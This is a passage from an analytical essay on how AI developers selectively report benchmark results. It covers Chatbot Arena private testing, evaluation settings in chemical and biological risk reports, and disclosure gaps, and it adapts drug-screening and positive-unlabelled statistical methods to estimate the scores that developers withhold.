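Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for these private tests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 of the site's head-to-head comparisons and asked the models in each one who had made them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for vision tasks. They found none from academic laboratories. The researchers could not see the private versions' final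 scores.

Meta put a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on the public leaderboard from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the leaderboard's organisers described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They also said they were adding the downloadable version.

Publishing only the best-scoring of several versions raises the published score, both because some versions please voters more and because some are lucky in the votes they receive. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect for a family of versions with an average score of 1200, but their figures for the gain are inconsistent. Their summary gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores are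 normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may submit private versions if the site has room and that it had tested nine for Cohere, where most of the paper's authors work.

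Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from the noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, publishing the higher score of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. One pair of each kind is too few to estimate the usual gain.

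The organisers' better argument is that people keep voting on the company's chosen version after release, and the new votes gradually remove the effect of early luck from its score. Any real advantage remains, but the score then correctly describes the released model, as long as the company released the version it tested.

That advantage may not extend far beyond the site. Singh and colleagues trained one model with no Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On a set of Arena questions, the model trained with Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons with a rival model, while the other won 23.5%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model trained with Arena data did slightly worse (65.9% against 66.5%). LMArena pointed out that this experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of the site's human voters.

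The site has since changed its rules to address lucky scores. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that began as an anonymous entry keeps a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. Once the site starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or suppress the score. But companies may still test several unreleased versions, see the results in private and withdraw any they like. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time, but the policy does neither.

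Companies can also report selectively on any benchmark they run on their own computers, where outsiders cannot see the results they withhold. The private versions on Chatbot Arena were discovered only because the public, including the researchers, could talk to them.

### Choosing the settings

A model's score also depends on how the tester runs the evaluation, including the prompt wording, answer format, available tools and time allowed. Developers benefit from settings that raise scores on useful capabilities, but a weak set-up favours them in tests for hazards because it can make a model look harmless even if it could help with a weapon under better conditions.

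Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined how much of this developers disclose. They checked each chemical and biological benchmark in the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped write. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the evaluations, all three then settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

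Of the 23 items in the comparison, 16 were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one benchmark and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Google's never met more than 5 of 19. No report fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusions.

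The o3 report shows how much a test's settings can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which each question has one correct answer, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version gave higher scores but hid o3's improvement over o1, and an apparent lack of improvement is a favourable finding when the ability tested is hazardous. OpenAI did not necessarily choose the easier version for that reason, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report.

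A developer can also publish a score without the comparison that would help readers interpret it. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors Gemini.

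Published AI evaluation results usually omit some of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

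Without the evaluation settings, readers cannot explain why two scores differ. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention that Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while an outside team reported 65.22%. Both gave the model five worked examples in the prompt, so something else must explain the difference.

### Choosing what to publish

First-party results come from the model's own developer, and third-party results come from anyone else. Comparing the two could reveal whether developers hold back their worst scores, but both are rarely available for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in their collection. That party was often an outside tester rather than the developer.

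Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 groups (52%). This is weak evidence of selective reporting, because different settings can produce gaps of that size and the threshold does not account for chance. The count also does not show whether the developers' scores were higher.

The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agentic benchmarks, which test models that carry out tasks on their own, and 12.5% on general benchmarks, but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure may be too low, because the collection draws on leaderboards, common testing software and voluntary contributions, which probably favour public benchmarks. Some of the most sensitive safety tests are private, like the 33 questions about biological weapons that Reed and colleagues found in Anthropic's report, and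 outsiders cannot publish their own scores on a test that only the developer has.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, from the same research coalition as *Evaluation Cards*, covers topics that are less useful for marketing a model, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The researchers compared 186 reports that developers released with their models against 248 later sources, most of them third-party. They rated the detail on each of seven topics from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough information to understand the evaluation and put it in context). First-party reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

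Part of that gap comes from how the team gathered its sources. The team gave a developer's report a zero for every topic it skipped, but found third-party papers by searching for work on those topics and kept only peer-reviewed ones. The ratings also measure detail, not whether the results were good or bad.

A company that once reported a figure in detail can't easily blame a lack of methods when it stops. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across all developers, the average rating for reporting of environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, though each quarter covers only a handful of models from a changing mix of companies.

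Some interviewees gave strategic reasons for the lack of reporting. One said of environmental impacts that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. By contrast, developers gave more detail on offensive and other sensitive content than on most topics, and interviewees linked this to business customers' worries about their reputations.

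### What happens after publication

A leaderboard can also nearly stop updating a model's published score. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 models as retired. The scores of those 205 models reflected older questions and comparisons with older models, while other scores kept changing as new votes came in. The site's policy allowed it to retire a model when cheaper models did better, so retirement depended partly on the score. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired.

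Developers also drop information from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared 24 pairs of successive model releases, checking which of 24 items of information about training each release disclosed. Later releases added an item 28 times and dropped one 38 times. A release can drop items even when its total stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the same model family, each disclosed 17 of the 24 items, but OLMo 3 had added three and dropped three.

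Islam and Zaman studied training data and computing resources, not evaluation scores, but the same method would work for evaluations. If a benchmark appears in one system card and not in the next, a reader can see the gap and ask the developer about it. A lost item does not mean that anyone withdrew the earlier document.

A score that was correct when published can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

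### The same score in two documents

Whether selective reporting favours high or low scores depends on the document, because the same score can support one claim and weaken another. In their 2025 reports, OpenAI and Anthropic used parts of LAB-Bench, a set of tests of how well models can help with biology research, to judge whether their models could help someone make a weapon. A high score is unfavourable in those reports but would be a selling point in a product announcement aimed at scientists.

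A company that reported selectively in both kinds of document would omit low scores from the announcement and high scores from the risk report. Suppose a model takes ten biology tests and scores 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The announcement gives the top three scores, which average 85, and the risk report gives the bottom three, which average 15. Pooling the six scores gives the true average of 50, but only because the two biases cancel. A correction based on the assumption that developers always withhold low scores would push the estimate from the risk report even further below the true average. The analyst has to determine which claim a document supports before deciding which results are favourable.

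### How far "only passes are published" is true

Developers do publish unfavourable results. Google released scores from hazard tests on which its model matched or beat human experts, though it left out the experts' scores. OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores for the virology test, and Anthropic gave the threshold it used for each benchmark. But these reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies withheld both passing and failing results. Reed and colleagues excluded them because they had published no report on their leading model, or too little information to compare.

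Developers also leave out information for reasons that have little to do with the score. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies omit sample questions and details of their methods partly because these could help attackers, reveal commercial secrets or end up in the training data of later models. Third-party results are also incomplete, because third parties mostly test well-known models from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China.

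*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) tested for selective reporting in scientific papers that compare AI with older methods of analysis. Many of these papers describe the computation required only in words, so the team checked whether authors were more likely to give a number when the AI had performed better. Across 1,122 comparisons, they found no sign of this (p = 0.814).

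The finding has limited bearing on AI developers, because it concerns scientists who were mostly not selling a model. The test also looked at whether reporting depended on performance, but the greater worry is that authors leave out costs because they are high. The paper's other counts give some reason for that worry. When AI replaced a scientific simulation, it was usually cheaper, and the papers gave usable cost figures for 137 of 297 comparisons (46%). When it replaced a traditional statistical method, it was usually more expensive, and they gave figures for 298 of 825 (36%). Authors may have been reluctant to report unflattering costs, or researchers who work with simulations may be more used to timing them.

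The claim that only passes are published is false if taken literally. It is closest to true for product announcements, where developers choose the benchmarks and have every reason to choose flattering ones. On Chatbot Arena, a company that tests many private versions can publish only its best score, which may still be poor. The most detailed risk reports do include unfavourable scores, and developers have more room to be selective about settings and comparisons than about which scores to report. Developers often report nothing about social impacts.

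Most of this evidence fits a weaker claim, that favourable results are more likely to be published. No one has measured how much more likely, because that would require the withheld results. Arena's organisers could measure it for their own site, since they have the scores of the model versions that companies tested privately and never released.

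## Applying the adjustment to an evaluation suite

Outsiders cannot see the results a developer withholds, but they could try to infer them from the published passes, as Watson and colleagues did for failed compounds. The application to AI evaluations here is new, and its numbers are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

### Matching the parts

| Drug screen | Evaluation suite |
|---|---|
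| The parasite | The AI model |
| A compound | An evaluation of that model |
| Activity against the parasite | The score, coded so that higher is more favourable |
| Screening cut-off | Publication threshold |
| Fingerprint | A description of the evaluation, or other models' scores on it |
| Vendor's catalogue | A catalogue of evaluations the developer could have run |
| Number of compounds screened | Number of evaluations run |

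The model takes the parasite's place because it stays fixed while the evaluations vary. For each evaluation in the catalogue, Bayes' rule would give the chance that the model passes, with *d* now the distance to the nearest published pass:

P(pass | *d*) = P(pass) × p(*d* | pass) / p(*d*).

The catalogue supplies p(*d*), as MolPort's did for compounds.

GlaxoSmithKline measured every compound the same way, so one cut-off worked for all of them. Evaluation scores have no common scale, so 70% might be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another. An analyst would need a separate cut-off for each evaluation, such as the score of the developer's previous model or of the best competing model, and would count any score above it as a pass.

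An evaluation suite also has far fewer passes than a drug screen has actives. The malaria dataset has 13,533 active compounds, whereas the developers of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 reported 40 and 43 benchmark results, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). Splitting 20 published passes in half, as Watson and colleagues split the actives, would leave each pass only ten possible neighbours and make the distances much too long. Comparing each pass with the other 19 would be better. Even then, if 12 of the 20 lie near another pass, the underlying share of such passes could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

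### Distance between evaluations

Chemists can compute a fingerprint from a compound's structure, but evaluations have no standard equivalent. An analyst could compare evaluations by their content or by how other models score on them.

To compare content, the analyst could give each evaluation a row of zeros and ones marking features such as "tests programming", "multiple choice" or "lets the model use tools", and then use the Tanimoto distance as before. If two evaluations have eight distinct features between them and share six, the distance between them is 0.25. Reuel and colleagues have already tagged hundreds of benchmarks with one or more of 18 subject categories. Those tags are too coarse to use alone, because a test of writing ten-line functions and a test of repairing a large program could both carry only the coding tag, making their distance zero.

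Comparing scores can reveal links between benchmarks that comparing their content would miss. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, are strongly correlated with results on AIME, a school mathematics competition. If that correlation holds, a published pass on AIME is some evidence that a model would also do well on SWE-bench Verified.

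However, correlation does not account for how hard the evaluations are. Suppose five models score 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95 on an easy test and 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 on a hard one. The correlation is perfect, so the distance is zero, but with a pass bar of 70 every model passes the first test and fails the second. Setting a separate bar for each test would reduce the problem. Another solution is to define the distance as the share of other models that pass one test and fail the other, which in this example is 100%.

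Either score-based measure needs models with scores on both benchmarks, and there may be few of them. Only 23.3% of the cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of models and benchmarks contain a score. If the gaps were random, two benchmarks would share fewer than five models. Well-known pairs share more because popular models and benchmarks account for much of the data, while obscure pairs may share none. The scores were also selectively reported. When sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave first priority to the developer's release announcement, and they warn that developers' figures may be too favourable.

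Watson and colleagues' method for comparing fingerprints could help researchers choose between distance measures. They checked how quickly the difference in activity between two compounds grew with the distance between them. Because distances under different fingerprints have different units, they compared the closest tenth of pairs under one with the closest tenth under the other, and so on. For evaluations, a researcher could run a full catalogue on some models with downloadable weights and see which measure's closest pairs most often agree on pass or fail. The best measure might vary between models, just as Watson and colleagues expect the best fingerprint to depend on the target.

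Where enough scores exist, agreement between other models' results is probably better than content for measuring how similar two tests are, because it is based directly on which tests models pass. But other companies' models haven't been run on a developer's private tests, so those tests can only be compared by content. This matters most for hazards, where many of the tests are private.

### An illustration with three distances

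Suppose an analyst sorts a catalogue of 1,000 evaluations by distance from the nearest published pass, and sorts the published passes by distance from one another.

| Distance from other published passes | Share of published passes | Share of catalogue | Chance of a pass if the base rate is 0.30 | Chance of a pass if the base rate is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 60% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
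| Middling | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Far | 10% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Near evaluations are three times as common among the passes as in the catalogue, so their chance of a pass is three times the base rate. The chance is equal to the base rate for middling evaluations and a fifth of it for far ones.

The first two columns of percentages fit base rates of 0.30 and 0.20 equally well. At 0.30, the model would pass 180 near evaluations, 90 middling and 30 far, and fail 20, 210 and 470. At 0.20, it would pass 120, 60 and 20, and fail 80, 240 and 480. In both cases, 60% of the passes are near, 30% middling and 10% far, and the full catalogue contains 200 near, 300 middling and 500 far evaluations. We could distinguish the two cases only by using the failures, which the developer has not published.

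The data do rule out high base rates. If the rate were 0.40, 240 of the 400 passes would be near, but the catalogue has only 200 near evaluations. The highest possible rate is 0.20/0.60, or one third, at which the model passes every near evaluation. The limit argument would give the same value, because its premise is that the model passes the evaluations closest to its known passes.

The cap is only as precise as the shares used to calculate it. If the 60% came from 12 passes out of 20, its plausible range would be 39% to 78%, and the cap could be anywhere between 26% and 51%.

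### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning is the general problem of working with known positives and a larger set of items that could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed in a patient but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. A benchmark missing from a system card is ambiguous in the same way as a record that doesn't mention diabetes, which may belong to a healthy person or to a diabetic who never saw a doctor.

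Most methods in this field assume that every positive item has the same chance of being labeled, whatever its features. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) named this assumption "selected completely at random". For evaluations, the probability that a pass is reported, *a*, would have to be the same for a programming test as for a translation test. The assumption still allows selective reporting, because the developer can hide every failure. It held in the malaria screen because GlaxoSmithKline published all the actives, so *a* was 1.

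Elkan and Noto proved a simple result from this assumption. For an evaluation with features *x*, the developer publishes a pass only if the model passes and the developer then chooses to report it, so

P(published | *x*) = P(pass | *x*) × *a*, and therefore P(pass | *x*) = P(published | *x*) / *a*.

An analyst can estimate the left-hand side of the first equation if the developer lists every evaluation it ran. Suppose it lists the 1,000 evaluations and has published 150 passes: 90 near, 45 middling and 15 far. The publication rates are 45%, 15% and 3%. If *a* is 0.5, dividing these rates by *a* gives chances of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.06, the same as in the table for a base rate of 0.30. If *a* is 0.75, the chances are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04.

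The value of *a* does not change the order of the evaluations or the ratios between them. A near evaluation is 15 times as likely to be a pass as a far one in both columns of the table. An auditor who wants to find failures could therefore start with the far evaluations without knowing the base rate. Ecologists face the same limit when they map a species from sightings alone. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) concludes that such records can at best show where a species is relatively common and cannot give calibrated probabilities of finding it.

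The analyst needs either *a* or the base rate to get actual probabilities. Here the analyst can calculate one from the other, because the base rate is the share of evaluations with a published pass, 15%, divided by *a*. But as in the 50-evaluation case, the analyst can't get either from the data alone. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) makes the same point about unlabelled items in general.

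Elkan and Noto offer ways to estimate *a*. Their preferred method averages the publication rate over the published passes. In a simulation where they labelled 20% of the positives, it gave 0.193, close to the true 0.2. The method relies on the assumption that any item resembling a known positive is certain to be positive, which is roughly true when the two classes hardly overlap. In the illustration they overlap considerably. The average is 0.6 × 45% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 32%, which implies a base rate of 47% and an impossible 142% chance of passing a near evaluation. Another of their estimators uses the highest publication rate, 45%, which gives the cap of one third again.

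Even these estimators require the published passes and the unlabelled items to come from a single list. Elkan and Noto point out that the base rate cannot be identified when the two come from separate sources. Watson and colleagues took theirs from separate sources, and someone comparing a system card with a public catalogue of benchmarks is usually doing the same.

### The base rate needs another assumption

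Statisticians call the highest base rate that fits the data the *maximal proportion*. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, set out how it relates to the true rate:

base rate = maximal proportion × highest chance of a pass for any kind of evaluation.

In the illustration, if the model's highest chance of passing any kind of evaluation is 0.90, the true base rate is 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.30. If that chance is 0.60, the base rate is 0.20. The cap of 1/3 is the true base rate only if there is some kind of evaluation that the model is certain to pass.

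*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) found that all the existing methods it identified that make no assumption about the shapes of the distributions estimate this maximum, openly or implicitly. In the related problem of learning from wrongly labelled data, *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) showed that the corresponding solution makes the two classes as different as the data allow. For evaluations, choosing the maximum would mean assuming that the hidden failures look as little like the published passes as the data allow.

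Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that would make the maximum correct. The strongest is that positives and negatives never overlap. The second is that some recognisable group of items contains only positives, and the third extends this to groups picked out by more complicated rules. The weakest, *irreducibility*, is that the distribution of negatives cannot be a mixture that includes the distribution of positives. In the illustration, irreducibility no longer holds once the model fails some near evaluations, because a portion of the failures could then have the same 60/30/10 pattern as the passes.

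A strong model may well be certain to pass some very easy tests. But those tests help only if developers are as likely to publish those passes as any others, and they have little reason to publish results on simple arithmetic. For harder evaluations, a few descriptive features are unlikely to guarantee a pass. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that no set of demographic facts makes a customer certain to buy a product. The limit argument would therefore usually overestimate the base rate, even if developers reported all their passes.

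*Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* shows that sightings alone can identify the probability of finding a species at a site if sampling is random, observers are equally likely to detect the species everywhere, and the probability varies between sites according to an assumed formula. The formula supplies the information missing from the sightings. Suppose the three distances in the illustration are equally spaced and the odds of a pass fall by the same factor at each step. A base rate of 0.20 then fits exactly, with odds of 1.5, 0.25 and about 0.042, each a sixth of the one before. A base rate of 0.30 does not fit, since the odds fall by a factor of 21 and then by a factor of about 7. But nobody can check from the passes alone whether the odds fall by the same factor at each step.

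In *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, Wang, Samarasekara and Stone found that one well-known method of this kind often gives unreliable estimates even when its stated conditions hold. They propose using some local knowledge instead of an assumed overall prevalence. Zhu and colleagues similarly prove that it is enough to know the chance of a positive for one group of items. For an evaluation suite, an outsider with access to the model could get this kind of information by running some of the tests.

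Suppose an outsider picks 40 near evaluations at random from the catalogue and the model passes 36 of them. The chance of passing a near evaluation is then about 90%, with a plausible range of 77% to 96%. Multiplying by one third gives a base rate of 30%, with a range of 26% to 32%. If the outsider had instead picked 40 middling evaluations and the model had passed 12, the estimate would also be 30%, but the range would be 18% to 45%, because the multiplier for that group is 1 instead of one third. The best tests for estimating the base rate are therefore the ones the model will probably pass. An upper limit would also help. If the outsider knew only that the model passes at most 95% of near evaluations, the cap on the base rate would fall from 33.3% to 31.7%.

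Elkan and Noto had to do this kind of checking in their own experiment with protein databases. They knew enough biology to guess that perhaps 10% of their 4,906 unlabelled records were positive. A manual search had found 348, or 7%.

All of these calculations, including the cap, assume that near, middling and far passes are equally likely to be published. Suppose the model would pass 500 of the 1,000 evaluations: 180 near, 150 middling and 170 far. The developer publishes 120 of the near passes, 60 of the middling and 20 of the far, perhaps because the near evaluations are programming tests and it sells a programming assistant. The published passes again divide 60/30/10, so the analyst calculates a maximum base rate of one third, although the true rate is one half.

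### When the number of evaluations is unknown

Watson and colleagues could determine the base rate from GlaxoSmithKline's count of screened compounds, but AI developers rarely disclose how many evaluations they have run. *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health* describes the same difficulty with plant pests. A hundred sightings would mean a prevalence of 10% if people had inspected 1,000 sites, but 0.1% if they had inspected 100,000.

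Suppose a developer publishes all of its passes, and there are 60, divided as in the illustration. If it ran 200 evaluations like those in the catalogue, the base rate would be 0.30. If it ran 300, the rate would be 0.20. Because the base rate is capped at one third, the developer must have run at least 180 evaluations, but the pattern of the passes sets no upper limit on how many it ran.

A developer can be asked how many evaluations it ran, but there is no agreed way to count them. Reuel and colleagues divide evaluations into five levels, from a family of related benchmarks down to a single scoring rule. In their example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version of the benchmark, as run by one testing company. A mathematics benchmark with seven subjects could count as one evaluation or seven. If a model passes on the overall average but in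 only five subjects, its pass rate is 100% by the first count and 71% by the second.

A developer also runs the same evaluation many times before release. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, researchers repeat benchmarks to track training, compare designs and choose which version to release, so the published scores are a small fraction of the total. A company could truthfully say that it had run 50 evaluations or 5,000, depending on whether it counted repeat runs. The useful count for the adjustment is the number of different evaluations it ran on the released model, counted at the same level as the published passes and the catalogue. Even that number gives the base rate only if the developer published every pass.

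### When developers run what they expect to pass

A drug company can screen a whole library without guessing in advance which compounds will work, but a developer can often predict how its model will do on a benchmark, since scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could use five of a model's public scores to predict the others with a typical error of about four points. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which evaluations are worth running.

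The adjustment would then estimate something other than the model's chance of passing. Suppose the model would pass 80% of the evaluations at every distance, but the developer wrongly expects it to struggle on those unlike its earlier successes.

| Distance | In catalogue | Run | Passed and published | Share of catalogue with a published pass | True chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 200 | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
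| Middling | 300 | 75 | 60 | 20% | 80% |
| Far | 500 | 25 | 20 | 4% | 80% |

The published passes again divide 60/30/10. An analyst who assumes a base rate of 0.20 will get chances of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04. These are correct as the chance that the developer ran the evaluation, saw a pass and published it, but they are much too low as estimates of whether the model would pass, especially for the far evaluations.

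Zhu and colleagues discuss a similar case in public health, where researchers want to know how many people have a condition that some conceal, such as smoking. The known positives are the people who report it. Comparing them with the general population can at best recover the share of people who both have the condition and report it.

If the analyst knew that the developer ran 250 evaluations to get its 200 passes, they would use a base rate of 0.80, and the formula would give a 240% chance of passing a near evaluation. This impossible result would show that the catalogue does not resemble the set of evaluations the developer ran, but it would not correct the estimate. If the developer also listed the titles of all 250, the analyst could use them as the pool instead of the catalogue. The 250 divide 60/30/10, as the passes do, so the formula would give every evaluation the correct 80% chance,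 on the further assumption that the evaluations nobody ran are no harder.

That assumption could easily be wrong. If the developer forecast every result correctly and ran exactly the evaluations the model would pass, all 200 evaluations it ran would be passes, and the other 800 in the catalogue would be failures. The chances of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04 would then be right, but the list of titles would suggest a pass rate of 100%. The published passes are the same in both cases, so to choose between them the analyst has to know why the developer left evaluations out, or run some of those evaluations.

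### Choosing the catalogue

A usable catalogue would list the evaluations the developer could have run to support a particular claim. It would leave out any that did not exist when the developer released the model, or that the model cannot take, such as image tests for a text-only model. It would also need to use the same counting rules as the list of published passes.

Public collections of scores are a starting point. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built theirs by collecting the official documents for a few recent models, adding every other model those documents mentioned, and repeating the process until no new ones turned up. They then added results from major leaderboards. Before filtering, they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 scores, or about 24 per model. A typical model would therefore have no published result on more than nine-tenths of the benchmarks. Many of those gaps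 probably have nothing to do with how well the model would have scored.

A collection built from published scores will also miss tests that a company wrote, ran and abandoned, and it may lack tests that every model fails. The collection could then resemble the published passes too closely, making a high base rate seem possible when the true rate is low. Developers choose evaluations inconsistently, and Reuel and colleagues describe the resulting gaps as extremely difficult to define.

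Widening the catalogue also changes the answer. The next table keeps the published passes at 60/30/10 and changes only the catalogue that the analyst compares them with.

| Catalogue | Near | Middling | Far | Highest possible base rate | Passes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 300 | 500 | 33% | 333 |
| With 1,000 irrelevant evaluations added | 200 | 300 | 1,500 | 17% | 333 |
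| With each near evaluation listed twice | 400 | 300 | 500 | 56% | 667 |

Adding 1,000 irrelevant evaluations, all far from the published passes, halves the highest possible base rate, although the model has not changed. At that rate, the chance of passing stays at 100% for a near evaluation and 33% for a middling one, but falls from 6.7% to 2.2% for a far one. The total number of passes also stays at 333, so padding affects an estimate of how many evaluations the model passes less than an estimate of the share it passes.

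The effect is different if the analyst takes the base rate from elsewhere. With the rate held at 0.30, the wider catalogue would give a probability of 1.80 for passing a near evaluation, which is impossible. Adding only 100 irrelevant evaluations would raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, which looks plausible, so the error would probably go unnoticed.

Duplicates, by contrast, raise the highest possible rate. It goes from 33% to 56% if each near evaluation is listed twice, for example as a benchmark and a slightly shortened version of it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged different versions of the same benchmark for a related reason, since a score on one version nearly determines the score on another. Merging the duplicates and variants reduced their collection from 316 benchmarks to 304 and from 188 models to 181.

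Ecologists face the same choice when they compare the places where people have seen a species with a background of other places. VanDerWal, Shoo and colleagues (2009), in *Selecting pseudo-absence data for presence-only distribution modeling*, used 12 species from the Australian Wet Tropics to study how far the background should extend, because this can affect the accuracy of the map. Ecologists can also draw the background from places where people recorded similar species by the same methods, so that it reflects where observers went.

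The equivalent for AI would be a catalogue of the evaluations that comparable developers reported for similar models at about the same time. It would exclude most irrelevant tests and give some idea of what a company in that position normally runs. But these developers also prefer to publish their successes, so tests on which every developer's models do badly could still be missing. An analyst could add those from independent testers' results and academic papers, choosing them by their relevance to the claim before looking at the model's scores.

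## Predicting unpublished scores from published ones

The drug-screening adjustment estimates only the chance of a pass. Another approach predicts the missing score, using the model's published scores and other models' results on the same benchmarks. If a developer reports science and mathematics scores but no programming score, researchers can estimate it from the programming scores of models with similar science and mathematics results. The approach works well when researchers hide published scores and try to recover them. Nobody appears to have tested it on scores that developers withheld because they were low.

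### Filling in the table

The table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has scores in only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells. Their program, BenchPress, fills in the rest with a *low-rank model*, which describes every score using a few numbers for the AI model and a few for the benchmark:

predicted score = overall average + model's level + benchmark's level + (u₁ × v₁) + (u₂ × v₂).

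A model's level is how far its average lies above or below the overall average, and a benchmark's level works the same way. The two u's describe the model's strengths, and the two v's describe how much the benchmark depends on them. In an invented example, suppose the overall average is 60, the model's level is +8 and the benchmark's is −15. The prediction from these alone is 53. If the model is relatively strong at coding (u₁ = 2) and the benchmark depends on coding (v₁ = 3), the prediction rises to 59. A slight mismatch on the second factor (−1 × 1) lowers it to 58.

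BenchPress calculates the levels from averages of the published scores. It then finds the u's and v's that best reproduce those scores. It solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. A penalty on large u's and v's keeps the program from overfitting to a handful of scores.

Before doing this, BenchPress stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where small differences mean more, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. Each score is then relative to other models' scores on the same benchmark, so reporting only easy benchmarks does not automatically give a model a high level.

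Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because two gave the smallest errors. The main pattern in the completed table is general strength, which is associated with higher scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second pattern separates long documents and coding from web research and competition mathematics. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table that had no gaps. But those parts were small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on 13, and they include only benchmarks with published scores for every model in the group.

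### Accuracy on hidden scores

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points from predicting each benchmark's average. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time. The paper reports medians because a few predictions had much larger errors.

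GPT-5.5 predicted scores more accurately than BenchPress when it was given the real names of the models and benchmarks along with scores from similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points, compared with 4.7 without the names. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest that the names let it use models' reputations and perhaps memorised leaderboards. Memorised scores would not directly help predict a result that nobody has published.

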